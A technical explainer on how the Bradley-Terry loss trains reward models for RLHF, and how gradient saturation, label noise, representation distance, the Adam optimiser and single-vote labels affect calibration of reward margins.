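# Gradient saturation in Bradley-Terry reward-model training

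## How a reward model is trained from pairs of responses

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train a language model, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They use comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and pick the better one.

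The standard loss for fitting a reward model comes from a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. With this loss, a pair of responses almost stops changing the reward model's weights once the model scores the preferred response far above the other. This effect is called gradient saturation, and it happens whether or not people would agree on the preference as strongly as the scores imply.

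In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), people compared one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and a network learned a reward from their choices. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues applied this method to summaries of Reddit posts in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues extended it to the mixed requests that customers sent to OpenAI's models. Most preference tuning still relies on Bradley-Terry models, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). The Bradley-Terry loss trains scalar reward models, which output a number. The main alternative is the generative reward model, which writes its judgement as text. *RRC* (2026) counts these as the two mainstream designs.

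### From a choice to a loss

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt, two responses to it, and a record of which response a labeller chose. Stiennon and colleagues released 64,832 such comparisons. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by asking labellers to rank between four and nine responses at once, then splitting each ranking into all its pairs (six pairs from four responses, 36 from nine). Many pairs from the same ranking share a response. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, so they kept all the pairs from a prompt in one batch. Lambert notes that training for one pass is still the usual practice.

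Most of these records carry a hard label, which records only which response won. A soft label would give the probability that a response wins. The 2017 project used both kinds, assigning all the probability to one clip when the choice was clear and splitting it evenly for a tie. Some annotators also grade how much better the winner is, but developers usually discard the grades and keep only "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label.

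Developers usually build the reward model from a language model that they have already fine-tuned. The language model's last layer converts its final hidden state, a vector of numbers that encodes the text so far, into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace that layer with a score head, a linear layer with a single output. In the common design, the head computes the score as a weighted sum of the coordinates of the hidden state at the response's last token, using learned weights.

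Bradley and Terry's model connects scores to choices. Suppose each item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge picks i over j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). A team three times as strong as its opponent then wins three games in four. Now write each strength as the exponential of a score, pᵢ = exp(rᵢ), and divide top and bottom by exp(rᵢ):

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

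Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The reward margin, Δ, is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one, and σ(Δ) is the probability that the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* compares this to chess ratings, where the difference between two players' Elo points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

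Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a single pair, this means making the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(Δ), small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

If the preferred response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5, the margin is 1.5, the predicted probability of the annotator's choice is σ(1.5) = 0.82, and the loss is −ln 0.82 = 0.20. If the annotator had chosen the other response, the margin would have been −1.5, the probability 0.18 and the loss 1.70.

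Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions under which human choices follow a logistic curve. Every response has a fixed true utility. Each annotator perceives that utility with some personal bias and picks whichever response looks better. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a standard logistic distribution, the share of annotators who pick a given response is exactly σ of the utility difference. A Gaussian distribution gives a different curve, that of Thurstone's 1927 model. Under the logistic assumption, a probability of 0.82 means that 82 in 100 annotators would choose the response.

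The 2017 project modified the plain curve by assuming a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people keep making mistakes even when one clip is far better than the other. That assumption caps the predicted probability at 95%, however large the margin. The losses that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues published for language models have no such cap.

The comparison data are also sparse. Each response is typically compared with only one other, once, so N responses yield N/2 comparisons, well short of the order of N log N that theory requires for estimating N separate scores. By contrast, the chatbot arena that Sun and colleagues discuss had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 language models, an average of over 26,000 per model. A reward model gets around this shortage by predicting the score from the hidden state, so that what it learns from one response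 carries over to similar ones. But the dataset still contains only one vote on each pair, not a vote share, so the model has to infer the probability for that pair from other pairs.

### Offset and scale

Only differences between scores enter the loss. The table takes the pair from above and applies the same change to every score.

| Change to every score | Preferred | Rejected | Δ | Implied probability | Loss |
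|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Add 10 | 12.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Halve | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Double | 4.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Adding 10 to every score doesn't change the loss. This constant, the reward offset, is therefore arbitrary, and it can even differ from one prompt to the next, provided that all responses to the same prompt share it. Practitioners set it by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with their labellers' demonstrations. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for the later stages of training a language model, warns against ranking datasets by their average reward scores, because Bradley-Terry scores have no common zero.

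Halving or doubling the scores keeps every pair in the same order but changes the implied probabilities. The reward scale, which is the typical size of score differences, therefore reflects how confident the model is. The usual accuracy metric doesn't measure this confidence because it counts only how often the preferred response scores higher, regardless of the margin.

### Calibration

To check whether the scale is right, we compare the model's probabilities with people's choices. A model is calibrated if the two agree. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) explains the idea with weather forecasts. When a calibrated forecaster gives rain a 30% chance, it rains 30% of the time. Similarly, among pairs where a reward model gives one response an 80% chance of winning (a score gap of about 1.39), that response should win 80% of the time. If it wins only 65% of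 the time, the model is overconfident and its score gaps are too wide.

With one vote per pair, this check works only on groups of pairs. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models by expected calibration error, the common summary figure. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins, takes the gap in each bin between the average predicted probability and the actual share of wins, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of pairs in its bin. A model that gives the higher-scored response a probability of 0.99 in every pair and is right 75% of the time has a calibration error of 0.24. A second model that ranks every pair the same way but always gives a probability of 0.75 has the same accuracy and an error of zero.

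Disagreement among labellers limits how confident a reward model should be. In Ouyang et al., labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, and the reward models predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy. As a rough guide, suppose that labellers choose independently and that every pair is equally contested. Agreement of about 73% then means that the favoured response wins about 84% of the time, a margin of only 1.65. Real datasets mix easy pairs with near coin-flips, so some much larger margins are justified, but a model that assigned a probability of 0.99 to one response in nearly every pair would be overconfident.

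Reward models are not always overconfident, though. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic researchers plotted accuracy against the score difference and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained only on helpfulness comparisons followed the curve very closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. The team typically trained for a single epoch, which may have helped. They also reported that calibration got worse at high scores, the region reinforcement learning pushes towards.

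A more recent study by Thies and colleagues covers more reward models but provides less evidence about pairs, because it measured calibration on RewardBench 2, where the model must pick the best of four responses. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate, with a strong but imperfect correlation. The study left to future work how miscalibration affects a language model that learns from the scores.

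### Where the scores go

After training, the reward model stands in for the annotators. In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon and colleagues subtract a penalty from the score, equal to β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for the response and the starting model's. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and β is the KL coefficient. The penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps responses close to those on which the reward model was trained. *Rufus-Air*, a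 recent example, uses an openly available Bradley-Terry model to supply the reward in its final stage, which runs on 75,815 prompts. A simpler use of a reward model, best-of-N sampling, does not change the policy; it draws N responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model used to improve a language model's outputs also needs only to get the order right, so any monotonic transformation of the true reward would do. If they are right, a badly calibrated margin is harmless as long as its sign is correct. The Anthropic researchers, by contrast, relied on calibration to trust that a policy that reaches a given reward will win human comparisons at a predictable rate, at least on familiar kinds of prompts and within the range of scores they had checked. They also conceded that there was "no good reason"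 to use the raw score as the reward, except that earlier work had done so. The argument from order is weaker for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N, because with a KL penalty the size of the score differences relative to β also matters.

Reward models can be confident and wrong. The same Anthropic study describes a few test pairs in which the model scored a fluent but misleading answer far above an honest admission of ignorance. Researchers had written the worst of these answers by hand, and the reward model was trained only on machine-written text, so the example is probably a failure to generalise and weak evidence about the loss. A subtler error is to rank a pair correctly but with too wide a gap between the scores.

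The loss multiplies each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(Δ), where Δ is the margin between the two scores. This factor is close to zero when the margin is large, so the loss has little further influence on those pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes this as implicit hard-example mining, because training concentrates on the pairs that the model scores as close. That description is fair when the wide margins are accurate. But a margin might imply that 99% of people would prefer one response when only 75% would. This raises the questions of whether anything in training brings such a margin back down and, if nothing does, whether the policy ends up worse.

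## How the gradient shrinks as the margin grows

The factor 1 − σ(Δ) follows from the Bradley-Terry loss in a few lines of calculus. Let r_w and r_l be the scores of the preferred and rejected responses, so that Δ = r_w − r_l and the loss is L = −log σ(Δ). The derivative of the logistic function is σ′(Δ) = σ(Δ)(1 − σ(Δ)). Therefore

dL/dΔ = −σ′(Δ) / σ(Δ) = −(1 − σ(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ)

The margin depends on the weights of the network, and the chain rule carries the derivative through to them:

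∇L = −σ(−Δ) · ∇(r_w − r_l)

The vector ∇(r_w − r_l) points in the direction that widens the margin fastest. Training moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, so each pair contributes a step along this vector, scaled by the gradient weight σ(−Δ). Lambert derives the same expression for direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces Δ with a difference of log-probability ratios but keeps the logistic factor, so experiments on DPO are also relevant to reward models.

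| Margin Δ | Probability given to the label | Loss | Gradient weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.0067 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| −3 | 0.047 | 3.05 | 0.953 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 5 | 0.9933 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |

The weight shrinks smoothly as the margin grows, with no threshold at which saturation begins. Beyond a margin of about 3, the weight is close to e^(−Δ), so each additional 2.3 points of margin divides it by ten. A pair at a margin of 5 has about 1/75 of the weight of a pair at zero, and a pair at 10 has about 1/11,000.

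As the margin becomes more negative, the weight levels off at 1. A pair that the model confidently ranks opposite to its label therefore has a weight close to 1, whether its margin is −5 or −50. When the two responses in a pair have similar scores, the weight is about 0.5, so badly misranked pairs have up to twice as much weight.

### Which pairs dominate a batch

Mislabelled pairs can dominate the gradient once the reward model has learned the underlying preference well. If five pairs in a batch of 100 are mislabelled and the model scores the truly preferred response 5 points higher in every pair, the 95 correctly labelled pairs would each have a margin of +5 and a combined weight of 95 × 0.0067 = 0.64. The margin is the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the other, so the five mislabelled pairs would each have a margin of −5 and a combined weight of 5 × 0.993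 = 4.97. They would supply about 89% of the summed gradient weight despite making up only 5% of the batch.

The errors have this much influence only once the model is confident. The next table repeats the sum at different stages of training.

| Margin of correct / mislabelled pairs | Summed weight of the batch | Share from the five mislabelled pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 | 50.0 | 5% |
| +1 / −1 | 29.2 | 13% |
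| +3 / −3 | 9.3 | 51% |
| +5 / −5 | 5.6 | 89% |

Reward models are usually trained for a single pass over the data, so each pair is used only once. A margin of +5 on a new pair means that the model has already learned the same thing from earlier, similar pairs.

The shrinking logistic weight is useful because it automatically shifts training towards the unsolved pairs. If the loss gave every pair the same weight, the 95 solved pairs would still contribute 95% of the total weight in the gradient long after the model had learned to rank them, diluting the influence of the few it still ranked wrongly. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) finds the same logistic factor in the gradient of a generative reward model and describes it as emphasising undertrained cases.

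But the weight depends only on the margin and the label, so a hard pair with a correct label can get the same weight as an easy pair with a wrong one. Label errors are common enough for this to matter. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) points out that preference data is noisy and often comes from language models acting as judges. Human labels are noisy too. Under the rough assumptions used above for Ouyang and colleagues' labellers, about one label in six goes against the majority, and many of those are honest disagreements that cleaning would not remove.

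The harm from a wrong label depends on the rest of the data. If a mislabelled pair resembles many correct ones, its gradient mostly narrows their margins a little, which raises their gradient weights and helps counteract the error. The risk is greater for unusual pairs, which have few similar correct pairs to counteract the error, and in training over several passes, where a large network can memorise individual mistakes. The 89% is also a share of the gradient weights, not of the final update. Gradients are vectors, so those from five errors partly cancel if they point in unrelated directions.

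The margin alone can't separate mislabeled pairs from hard ones. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), researchers flipped preference labels at random and trained a second, small network to weight the pairs during DPO. The learned weights for clean and flipped pairs differed clearly with 20% or 30% of labels flipped, but were very similar at 40% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues. The distinction can therefore be learned at moderate noise, but not with the plain loss alone.

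Correct labels can also get too much weight when the difference between the responses hardly matters. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2026) gives a deliberately extreme example in which the true rewards are known. In one pair, the rewards are far apart and the model gives the better solution a probability of about 50%, so the gradient weight is 0.50. In another, the rewards are almost equal and the model gives the slightly better solution only 8%, so the weight is 0.92. The trivial mistake gets nearly twice the weight of the important one. With human preferences, the equivalent is a pair on which people are almost evenly split. If the model is confident about such a pair, close to half of people's labels would contradict it and produce a weight near 1.

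### The second factor: representation distance

Besides the gradient weight, the formula has a second factor, ∇(r_w − r_l), whose length also varies from pair to pair. In *When Distance Distracts* (ICML 2026), Xie, Bai and colleagues trace much of this variation to the representation distance, which is the distance between the final hidden states of the two responses.

For the score head the result is exact. Let h_w and h_l be the hidden states, u the head's weights and b its constant term. The score is r = u·h + b, so the constant cancels from the margin:

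Δ = u · (h_w − h_l)

The gradient of the margin with respect to u is then simply h_w − h_l, and the length of the head's gradient is

‖∇_u L‖ = σ(−Δ) · ‖h_w − h_l‖

The distance between the hidden states also affects how far one update moves the margin. With the hidden states held fixed, a plain gradient step with learning rate η adds η·σ(−Δ)·(h_w − h_l) to the head's weights, which raises the same pair's margin by η·σ(−Δ)·‖h_w − h_l‖². If two pairs have the same gradient weight but the hidden states in one are twice as far apart, that pair's margin rises four times as much.

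For the backbone, the language model underneath the head, Xie and colleagues obtain only an upper bound. Let J_w and J_l be the Jacobians, matrices that record how the two hidden states respond to small changes in the backbone's weights φ. The chain rule gives

∇_φ L = −σ(−Δ) · (J_w − J_l)ᵀ u

The derivation then assumes a form of smoothness: if two responses have similar hidden states, those states also respond similarly to changes in the weights. In symbols, ‖J_w − J_l‖ ≤ C·‖h_w − h_l‖ for some constant C. Combining the head and the backbone gives

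‖∇L‖ ≤ σ(−Δ) · k · ‖h_w − h_l‖, with k = √(1 + C²‖u‖²)

If the assumption holds, a pair with nearly identical hidden states cannot produce a large gradient, though the bound does not guarantee a large gradient for a distant pair. The assumption is fairly strong, since two different texts could reach nearly the same final hidden state through different intermediate computations, and a change in the network's weights could then affect their hidden states differently.

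Xie and colleagues therefore checked how closely the distance tracks the full length of ∇(r_w − r_l). The correlation was 0.93 in Gemma-2b-it, a small open model from Google. In Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training. The distance is a good stand-in for the full length in these two models, though weaker early in Llama's training.

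Their main measurement separates the effect of representation distance from that of the gradient weight, σ(−Δ). They sorted preference pairs into bins with nearly equal margins, so the weight was almost constant within each bin. Within every bin, the gradient grew with the representation distance. Two pairs on which the model was equally wrong could therefore produce updates of very different sizes.

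The distance between the hidden states can outweigh the prediction error. Suppose, using invented distances, that the model ranks one pair wrongly with a margin of −0.5, and the pair's hidden states are 1 unit apart. The head's gradient has length 0.62 × 1 = 0.62. The model ranks a second pair correctly with a margin of +3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, and its hidden states are 20 units apart. The gradient for this pair is larger, with length 0.047 × 20 = 0.95.

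Xie and colleagues examined RewardBench, a test set for reward models that sorts its pairs into Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. The Reasoning pairs were the most affected, with the smallest average gradients and the smallest representation distances. In a typical Safety pair, one response refuses a harmful request and the other complies, so the texts are very different. The two texts in a Reasoning pair can be almost identical. In one of the paper's examples, the two programs differ by a single letter. The task is to write a Go function that finds the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The correct program tests whether each divisor j is prime. The wrong one tests n instead, so the test always fails and the function always returns 1.

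When a pair's hidden states nearly coincide, its gradient is weak because the distance between them is short. Since Δ = u·(h_w − h_l), the margin can never exceed ‖u‖ times this distance, so the pair must have a small margin and its gradient weight stays near 0.5. Saturation instead weakens the gradients of pairs that the model separates widely in the labelled order. The strongest gradients come from pairs whose hidden states are far apart and which the model ranks against their label. Mislabelled pairs with obviously different responses fit that description well.

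A weak gradient is sometimes desirable for pairs whose hidden states are close. Xie and colleagues distinguish two reasons for this closeness. The responses may be near-duplicates, or they may differ in one decisive detail that the backbone fails to separate. A weak gradient protects the model from noise in the first case but removes the training signal it most needs in the second. The plain loss treats both cases alike. Their training data was mostly human-annotated or curated, and they had filtered out pairs with identical ratings, which makes the second case more likely. Their remedy, NormBT, divides out the distance, which would be riskier on data with many near-duplicates.

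The measurements cover only the length of the gradients, not their direction, in two models with about two and three billion parameters. Xie and colleagues also caution that the link between reasoning and short distances is specific to this set of pairs. A reasoning dataset with very different solutions could show the opposite pattern.

The second factor also changes during training. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that Bradley-Terry training spreads the lengths of the hidden states too widely, and Xie and colleagues observed that the typical representation distance drifted as training progressed. A pair whose margin stays constant can therefore produce a larger or smaller gradient at different points in the same run.

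### What Adam changes

How far the weights move depends on both the gradient and the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies the gradient by a learning rate, so when the gradients shrink tenfold, the updates do too. Most deep-learning projects instead use Adam or one of its variants, and Adam adjusts the step for each parameter separately.

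Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, define the update through two running averages for every parameter. One, m, averages recent gradients, and the other, v, averages their squares. After a correction for the start of training, Adam moves the parameter by

−α · m / (√v + ε)

where α is the learning rate and ε is a tiny constant, 10⁻⁸ by default, that prevents division by zero. If we multiply every gradient by a constant c, then m grows by c and √v also grows by c. Leaving ε aside, the two cancel and the step stays the same. In the batch example, the summed gradient weight fell from 50 to 5.6 as the margins widened. SGD would pass that ninefold fall on to the updates, but Adam need not.

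*Unit Scaling* (2023), a paper on low-precision training, states two conditions for the cancellation: the scaling factor must be constant over all time steps, and ε must be zero. Saturation violates the first condition because the gradient weights fall during the run. Whether Adam compensates then depends on how quickly the earlier, larger gradients decay out of v. Under Kingma and Ba's default settings, m averages over roughly the last 10 steps and v over roughly the last 1,000.

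Many reward-model runs are shorter than that. Xie and colleagues trained on 80,000 pairs in batches of 256, or about 312 updates. Suppose a parameter's gradient is steady for the first half of such a run and then drops to a tenth of its size. At the end of the run, v still includes the large early gradients, and Adam's step is about 15% of its size before the drop, so Adam offsets only a small part of the shrinkage. If v averaged over 20 steps instead of 1,000, the step would recover to about 98%. A uniform fall in the gradients can therefore leave Adam's updates almost unchanged, but in a short run with default settings it will still shrink them.

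Adam's step also shrinks when successive gradients disagree, because disagreement lowers m/√v, which Kingma and Ba call a signal-to-noise ratio. Late in training, when a few label errors dominate each batch and push in unrelated directions, their contributions largely cancel in m but still accumulate in v. Adam should then take smaller steps, even if the individual gradients remain large.

Adam's constant ε matters only when gradients are extremely small. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (Fan and Szepesvári, 2026) analyses this for logistic regression on separable data, which some linear rule classifies without error. While the gradients are large compared with ε, Adam's steps depend mainly on the sign of each gradient. Once the gradients fall well below ε, the steps become proportional to them, as in ordinary gradient descent. A reward model would reach this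 second phase only if nearly all its pairs were saturated, and contested or mislabelled pairs normally prevent that.

This theory carries over most directly to a reward model with a frozen backbone. Training the score head is then logistic regression on the differences h_w − h_l, a special case of the equivalence that *From Approximation to Emergence* describes. On separable data, the optimiser affects which solution the head approaches, even after the head ranks every training pair correctly. Gradient descent approaches the direction that maximises the smallest margin relative to the length of the weight vector. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam with ε set to zero instead maximises the smallest margin relative to the largest absolute weight. Fan and Szepesvári show that with a small positive ε, Adam first approaches this second solution and moves towards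 the gradient-descent solution only much later, a shift that can make predictions on new data better or worse.

These results assume that every update uses the whole dataset, but reward-model training uses small batches. *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs datasets on which Adam approaches the gradient-descent solution instead when it updates after each example. We therefore can't predict from the theory which solution a real reward model will reach.

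Adam has much less effect on the relative weight of pairs within a batch, because it rescales the gradient only after the training code has averaged it over the pairs. In the example, the mislabelled pairs already account for 89% of the summed weight at that point.

Stepka, Potosnak and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models*, tested this mechanism in a small forecasting network. They trained it on three artificial signals whose scales multiplied the gradients by 1, 10 and 100. Under SGD, the network learned the largest signal about 50 times faster than the smallest. Adam narrowed the gap to about tenfold, with the network reaching the same accuracy after about 10 steps on the largest signal, 20 on the middle one and 105 on the smallest. When they removed the scale factors from the loss, the network learned all three signals in about 10 steps. In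 a separate control, the gap persisted when they fixed the overall length of the gradient at 1, which suggests that the mixture within each batch causes it.

Applying this to reward models is an inference. In the forecasting experiment, the largest signal stopped dominating once the network had learned it, and the network could then learn the others. The signal from a wrong label that contradicts the rest of the data doesn't fade in the same way, because its weight stays near 1 unless the model learns the mistake. But Adam could help some saturated pairs, because it sets a separate step for each parameter. If a parameter matters only to those pairs, its v eventually becomes small too, and Adam enlarges the step. Xie and colleagues trained their reward models with SGD and momentum, so their results do not show how much of the distance effect would remain under Adam.

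## Why the loss does not correct a margin that is too large

Suppose 75% of people prefer response A to response B, and let Δ be A's score minus B's. A calibrated reward model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a margin of Δ = ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. A model with a margin of 5 gives A a 99.3% chance. Whether training reduces that margin depends on what the dataset records about the pair.

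### One vote or a vote share

If the dataset records the share p of people who chose A, the loss for the pair is an average over the two possible votes:

L(Δ) = −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ)

The derivative of the first term is −p(1 − σ(Δ)) and that of the second is (1 − p)σ(Δ). Together they give

dL/dΔ = σ(Δ) − p

Training therefore raises the margin when the implied probability is below p and lowers it when the probability is above p. The gradient is zero only at the calibrated margin.

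Each pair usually gets a single vote. If that vote is for A, the label is 1 instead of 0.75, and the gradient becomes σ(Δ) − 1. This is negative at every finite margin, so training on the pair always pushes its margin up.

| Margin Δ | Implied probability | Gradient with p = 0.75 | Gradient with one vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.25 | −0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 2 | 0.88 | +0.13 | −0.12 |
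| 3 | 0.95 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 5 | 0.993 | +0.24 | −0.0067 |

At a margin of 5, training on the vote share produces a gradient of +0.24, which pushes the margin down. Training on the single vote produces a gradient of −0.0067, which still pushes it up slightly. Saturation therefore does not make the margin too large, since the margin would have grown faster if the single vote's gradient had stayed strong. The margin becomes too large because the single vote never pushes it down. Label smoothing adds an artificial downward push by training towards a probability slightly below 1.

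The loss does give the right gradient on average. The recorded vote goes to B one time in four, and the gradient is then σ(5) = +0.993. Averaging over both cases gives 0.75 × (−0.0067) + 0.25 × 0.993 = +0.24, the same as for the vote share. The gradient from a dissenting vote is e^Δ, or about 148, times as large as the gradient from an agreeing one. The Bradley-Terry loss would therefore correct overconfidence quickly if every pair had enough votes, but when each pair has only one, three-quarters of such pairs contain no dissenting vote.

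The same formula can be used to detect the problem on held-out data. The expected loss on a new vote is 0.56 at the calibrated margin of 1.10, but 1.26 at a margin of 5. That is worse than the 0.69 a model would get by predicting 50% for every pair. Accuracy is 75% at both margins, so the problem is visible in the held-out loss but not in the accuracy.

### Correction from similar pairs

When a pair has only one vote, any correction has to come from dissenting labels on other pairs with similar features.

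In an invented example, annotators make four comparisons between a detailed answer and a short one. They choose the detailed answer in the first three and the short one in the fourth. The reward model has only one weight, a, which measures how much it favours detail, so every pair has the same margin, a, in favour of the detailed answer. The four gradients add up to 4(σ(a) − 0.75). Training settles at the calibrated value, a = 1.10, and only the fourth pair pushes a down.

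If the model also has a separate weight for each pair, representing features of the text that appear nowhere else in the data, it can fit all four labels. Training keeps the weight on detail positive and lowers the fourth pair's own weight until the model's preference on that pair matches the label. That pair's gradient then shrinks like the others, and the loss no longer limits how large the weights grow.

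The shared weight on detail also grows too large. As in the separable problems discussed above, gradient descent eventually approaches the direction with the largest minimum margin. If all five features are equally strong, that direction puts 0.4 on the shared weight for each unit of training margin. When the training margins reach 5, the shared weight is about 2, and the model gives the detailed answer in a new pair a probability of about 0.9, although the correct figure is 0.75. At training margins of 10, the probability is about 0.98.

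A margin that is too large escapes correction in this way only if the model trains on the same pair, or a very similar one, more than once. In a single pass over the data, the model has not yet fitted the label of the next pair, so the gradient on that pair, averaged over the possible votes, is σ(Δ) − p, just as if the dataset contained the vote share p. This is a good reason to train for one epoch, but doing so does not fully prevent the problem. Ouyang and colleagues' reward model overfitted within a single pass when pairs that shared a response were scattered across batches.

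One pass also doesn't help if dissenting votes were discarded before training, as in datasets that reduce several votes on a pair to one verdict. If three people vote independently on a 75–25 pair, the majority picks A 84% of the time, which corresponds to a margin of 1.69. With five voters, the figures are 90% and 2.16. A model perfectly calibrated to those majority labels is overconfident about individual people's preferences. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes a Bradley-Terry model trained on such aggregated labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Its test separates pairs by how much the annotators agreed, which a single accuracy figure does not show.

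### What early stopping guarantees

*Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that logistic regression can be calibrated at one point in training and badly calibrated later in the same run. Each example in the paper's setting is a feature vector x drawn from a Gaussian distribution, with a label drawn from a true logistic model with weights w*. For a reward model with a frozen backbone, x is again the difference between the two hidden states, and the fitted weights w are the score head.

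They define calibration error as the average squared gap between the model's probability and the true one:

C(w) = E |p(w; x) − Pr(y = 1 | x)|²

Two further conditions matter. First, the labels are noisy, so even the true model mispredicts some of them. Second, the features have at least as many independent directions as there are training examples, so some linear rule fits every training label, including the ones the true model mispredicts.

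If gradient descent runs indefinitely under these conditions, the weights grow without limit while their direction settles. Nearly every predicted probability approaches 0 or 1, while the true probabilities stay in between, so the expected loss on new examples goes to infinity. Wu and colleagues prove that the calibration error then stays above a positive constant, exp(−C‖w*‖_Σ), where C is a fixed number and ‖w*‖_Σ measures the strength of the true signal. This bound doesn't depend on the number of examples, so more data would not help as long as the model could still fit every label.

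Suppose gradient descent instead stops when the training loss first falls to the level that the true weights would achieve on the same data with all but their most important components set to zero. The expected loss then approaches the best achievable value as the dataset grows. The calibration error also goes to zero, because it is at most half of the excess loss. In the 75–25 example, the true probabilities give an average loss of about 0.56. A model with a training loss far below that has begun to fit which person happened to vote on which pair.

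Nobody knows the true weights in practice, so the theorem shows only that a good stopping point exists. A developer would look for it with held-out data. The proof also connects early stopping to a penalty on the squared length of the weights. When the penalty's strength is 1/(ηt), for learning rate η and step t, the early-stopped and penalized solutions point within 45 degrees of each other and differ in length by a factor of at most about 3.4.

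The assumptions limit what this implies about reward models. Hidden-state differences are not Gaussian, and human choices may not follow a logistic curve. If human choices don't, the early-stopping theorem still bounds the loss (under a milder condition on the features) but no longer bounds the calibration error. The theorem also covers only full-batch gradient descent started from zero with a fixed learning rate, not small batches or Adam.

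The proof that the weights diverge assumes that the features are fixed and that the model can fit every label, and these conditions are hard to satisfy together. A score head typically has a few thousand weights, and Stiennon and colleagues' dataset had 64,832 comparisons. With the backbone frozen, the head usually can't fit that many noisy labels, so its weights don't diverge. A fully fine-tuned model has billions of weights and probably can fit them, but its features change during training, so the proof doesn't apply. The result therefore describes a risk of training for many epochs on a small dataset. One-epoch training is closer to early stopping, although the end of the first epoch may not be the right place to stop.

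### What expected calibration error measures

Almost all measurements of reward-model calibration use expected calibration error (ECE), the binned average introduced earlier. In symbols, for n predictions sorted into bins B₁, …, B_M,

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where conf is the average predicted probability in a bin and acc is the share of those predictions that came true. Ten bins of equal width are standard.

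If the evaluator always records the probability of the response that the annotator preferred, that response wins every time, so the observed frequency is 100% in every bin. *RewardUQ* avoids this by entering each preference pair twice, once in each order with the label reversed. The evaluator can also record the probability of whichever response the model scores higher and count how often the annotator preferred that response.

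Expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the choice of bins, and errors within a bin can cancel. Suppose a model gives one response in every pair a 0.75 probability of being preferred. In half the pairs, annotators always prefer that response, and in the other half they split evenly. The response is preferred 75% of the time overall, so the ECE is zero, even though the predicted probability is wrong for every pair. A low ECE shows that the margins are right on average at each level of confidence, but they may still be wrong for particular kinds of pairs.

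A bigger problem is that a benchmark's label records which response is correct or better, not the share of people who would choose it. The model in the earlier example assigns 0.99 to A on pairs where people split 75–25. If the label is the majority verdict, the model is right every time and its ECE is 0.01. Measured against individual votes, its ECE is 0.24. A model that assigns the true figure of 0.75 would have an ECE of 0.25 on the benchmark and zero on the votes. The model that exaggerates agreement therefore scores better on the benchmark.

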